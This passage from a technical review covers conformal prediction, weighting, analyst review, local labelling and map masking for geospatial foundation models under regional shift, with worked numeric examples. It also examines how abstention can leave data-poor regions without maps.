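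Both forms of the guarantee hold only on average. Prediction sets that contain the true label for 90% of all scenes may contain it for 95% of farmland scenes and 60% of wetland scenes. *From Kriging to Spatial AI* (2026), a review of spatial statistics, warns that an acceptable average can hide too many misses in places far from the observations.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means that the new scene could swap places with any calibration scene without changing the probabilities. A new region breaks this assumption. If the model does worse there, the new scores tend to fall near the top of the ranking instead of being equally likely to fall anywhere in it.

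Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, measured the effect on satellite images with a coverage target of 90%. On FMoW, prediction sets from a model trained and calibrated on a data-rich region such as the Americas missed the true label far too often elsewhere. On PovertyMap, which involves predicting household wealth from images, ranges calibrated only on urban or only on rural places contained the true value as little as about 60% of the time in the other kind.

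Their simplest remedy is to make one set from each known region's calibration data and take the union. This keeps the guarantee for any mixture of those regions, but not for a region outside them. The union can be large, so they also developed a version that produces smaller sets. Yang and Jin warn that a region with few calibration scenes may still get sets too wide to be useful.

### Weighting the calibration scenes

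When the new region has the same kinds of scenes in different proportions, weights can restore the guarantee:

weight of a scene = how common such scenes are in the new region / how common they are in the calibration data

The threshold is then roughly the score below which 90% of the total weight lies. Suppose snow appears in 10 of 100 calibration scenes but in 40% of the new region. Each snow scene gets a weight of 4 and each other scene a weight of 0.67. Relying so heavily on ten scenes has a cost, which the effective sample size measures:

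effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In this example it is 100² / 200, or 50, so the 100 scenes are worth about as much as 50 unweighted ones.

Weighted conformal prediction has three requirements, and *KMM-CP* (2026) states the first two formally. First, the relation between images and labels must be the same in the calibration data and the new region. Second, every kind of scene in the new region must also be possible in the calibration data. If the calibration data has no mangroves, reweighting it can't correct for mangroves in the new region. Third, the user must know the weights exactly. In practice, users have to estimate them from unlabelled images, and *Multi-source conformal prediction* (Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury, 2026) points out that this is hard when the data has many dimensions, as embeddings do.

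*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) reports the most relevant Earth observation test. It used PovertyMap with nine held-out countries that had passed a check for overlap with the calibration data. The test compared rules for choosing a threshold that would let the model's risk exceed a set limit in no more than 5% of trials. Risk exceeded the limit in 26–29% of trials with unweighted rules, 18.7% with the standard weighted rule, and 1.6% with Lou and Luo's own method. The standard weighted rule controls only the average risk over many calibration sets, so it does not guarantee the 5% target. The new method also accounts for uncertainty in each calibration set, which makes its thresholds more cautious.

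This is good evidence that weighting helps in new countries that resemble the calibration data. It is weak evidence about the least familiar countries, because the overlap check removes them first.

*Multi-source conformal prediction* reports that the true label was in 88.6% of prediction sets on FMoW, close to the 90% target. But Hore and colleagues had calibration data from all five regions in the test, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform in a new region. Asia and Europe were still harder than the other three. The median set contained about 7 of the 62 labels, which is a long list for an analyst who needs one answer.

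*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) tests conformal prediction sets on wildlife images from new camera sites. Unweighted sets missed the true animal too often, while weighted sets stayed near the 80% coverage target on average. Limiting the largest weights made the results more consistent across trials.

*GeoConformal prediction* (2024) proposes a simpler weight that favours calibration points near the new location. This suits a map with gaps between its training points. The weight is less convincing for a new region, since in the earlier example, data from Tenerife was more useful for the wildfire near Athens than data from its neighbour.

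No weighting method can detect a change in how images correspond to labels. Lou and Luo include a term for this change in their error bound and show that it cannot be estimated from unlabelled images. If a crop in the new country looks like a different crop in the old one, the threshold can be wrong even when the weights are perfect.

### Review by an analyst

Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues propose sending flagged scenes to analysts or to more accurate models, and showing the reviewer which signals caused each flag. They have not measured how many bad maps the reviewers would correct. Reviewers may also need data that the model did not have. If the model mapped a forest flood from an optical image, a reviewer looking at the same image cannot see the water under the canopy either, and needs radar or a report from the ground.

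*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* surveyed 11 ecology and conservation researchers at one organisation. Ten said they check maps by eye against sharper images, and nine said they compare them with field data. This suggests that reviewing what a detector flags would fit their habits, though the sample is very small.

Reviewers find more failures in the same amount of time if they start where failures are most common among the flagged maps. In the two-region example, 31% of the flagged maps in the first region are failures, compared with 80% in the second. A team that can review 5,000 of the 7,600 flagged maps finds 4,000 failures if it reviews only the second region, but about 2,720 if it reviews all of the first region's flagged maps before starting on the second.

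### A few local labels

Of the possible responses, collecting local labels has the strongest evidence. In the wildfire study by Stark and colleagues, a few small blocks of local labels were more useful than a far larger set from elsewhere. Local labels also help to reset a threshold, although 50 local images were not always enough for the floods that Nisfer and colleagues tested. A flood changes how common each class is, and *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that such a change can break the conformal guarantee even if the images look the same. It recommends a new calibration set for each new setting.

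Flagged scenes are the most useful to label for retraining. To estimate how many failures the detector missed, the user also needs to label a random sample of accepted scenes, because the missed failures are all among them.

Suppose the detector flags 2,600 of 10,000 scenes in a new region, and a user labels 50 random scenes from each group. The maps fail for 15 of the flagged scenes and 2 of the accepted ones. Scaled to the whole region, that is about 780 failures among the flagged scenes and 296 among the accepted ones, so the overall failure rate is about 11% and the detector catches about 72% of failures. The raw rate of 17 failures in 100 labels is too high because flagged scenes make up half the sample but only 26% of the region. This is a small version of the probability sampling that Wadoux and colleagues recommend.

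The estimate is still rough, because two failures in 50 accepted scenes is compatible with a true failure rate of 1% to 13%. The detector could therefore be catching anywhere from 44% to 91% of failures. Most further labels should go to accepted scenes to narrow this range. Labels used to retrain the head or reset the threshold cannot also be used for this estimate, because they would make the new system look better than it is.

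### A model trained locally

A user with more labels could train a separate model for the region. Nobody seems to have tested this on scenes that a detector flagged, so the evidence for it is indirect. Supervised networks such as U-Net match GFMs in several of the flood comparisons, but they were trained on hundreds of labeled images, and a neglected region rarely has that many.

Training a local head on the existing encoder needs far fewer labels, and the wildfire result is evidence that it can work. However, the head can't distinguish two things if the encoder gives them the same embedding. A simple test is to train the local head and a small U-Net on the same local labels and compare them on held-out local scenes. If both do badly, the likely cause is the images or the labels, and a different sensor may help more than a different model.

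### A mask on the published map

When nobody can review or relabel the scenes, the publisher can leave them blank on the map. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend limiting a map and its stated accuracy to the area of applicability. In their simulation, the cross-validation error was closer to the true error inside that area than over the whole map, including in the separate region.

This evidence concerns the accuracy claimed for the map. A mask can still leave wrong predictions in the area it keeps. In the Carpathian forest study, such a mask would have removed about a third of the mountain range's forest, and nobody checked how many of the removed predictions were wrong.

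Masked areas of a map need their own colour and legend entry. If a flood map shows "no prediction" and "no water" the same way, readers will assume a masked town is dry. Anyone reporting the total flooded area should also give the size of the masked area, because the total leaves out any flooding there.

A softer option is to publish the prediction with its uncertainty. In the same survey of ecology and conservation researchers, 5 of the 10 who answered said that a clear display of where the model is confident and uncertain would most increase their trust in its output, and 3 chose high accuracy on benchmarks. Such a display is only as reliable as the model's confidence estimates, which are poor for GFMs under cloud.

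### Who ends up without a map

Abstention protects users from bad maps, but it is likely to withhold the most maps in places with the least data. In the two-region example, the detector accepts 74% of scenes in the first region and 50% in the second. If an agency publishes maps only where the remaining risk is below 5%, the second region gets none. That region may also have fewer local surveys to fall back on.

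The effect on accuracy can also be unequal. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), by Jones and colleagues, shows that abstaining can raise average accuracy while widening the gap between groups. The wider gap is visible only when accuracy is measured separately for each group.

This depends on how well the detector works in each group. With the same error rates in both regions, abstention narrows the difference in risk from 40 percentage points to about 17. Now suppose that in the second region the detector is no better than chance and flags half of the failures and half of the good maps:

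| | 10% failures | 50% failures | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no abstention | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Risk among accepted maps | 2.7% | 50% | 22% |

Overall risk falls from 30% to 22%, but the gap between the regions grows from 40 to 47 percentage points. The second region loses half of its maps without any benefit.

A separate threshold for each region can equalise either the risk or the share of scenes accepted, but rarely both. Equalising risk gives the harder region even fewer maps, while equalising acceptance leaves its users with more errors. Equal risk may matter more for evacuation, but for deciding where to send surveyors, a rough map is often better than none. Map users are better placed to make that choice than the people who train the detector.

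Jones and colleagues found that abstention can work well when the model is equally accurate across groups before it abstains. That is a reason to use the first local labels to improve the head in the weakest region, and to adjust the detector afterwards. Reviewers can also reduce the inequality by mapping flagged scenes by hand, which fills the gaps that abstention leaves.

### What developers could release

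Much of the work of building a detector is the same for every user of an encoder, so the encoder's developer could do it once. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues ask developers to publish cluster centres of the pretraining embeddings and percentiles of the pretraining locations' physical attributes. SHRUG-FM's 64 centres take up only about 100 kilobytes, and a hundred cut points for each physical attribute come to only about 2,000 numbers.

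The cluster centres are of little use without the spread of each cluster, the exact steps for preparing an image, and the way the software scales distances. A few example images with their expected scores would let users check their setup. Users of precomputed embeddings would also benefit from knowing how many clear observations were used for each pixel.

These releases describe what is unfamiliar to the encoder, but that unfamiliarity was only weakly related to failure in SHRUG-FM's own tests. Developers who also release a trained task head could help users further by publishing the locations of the head's labelled scenes, the embeddings and errors of held-out scenes, and the detector's missed failures and false alarms by region. With the embeddings and errors, a user could weight the held-out scenes to resemble a new region and set a first threshold before collecting any labels there.
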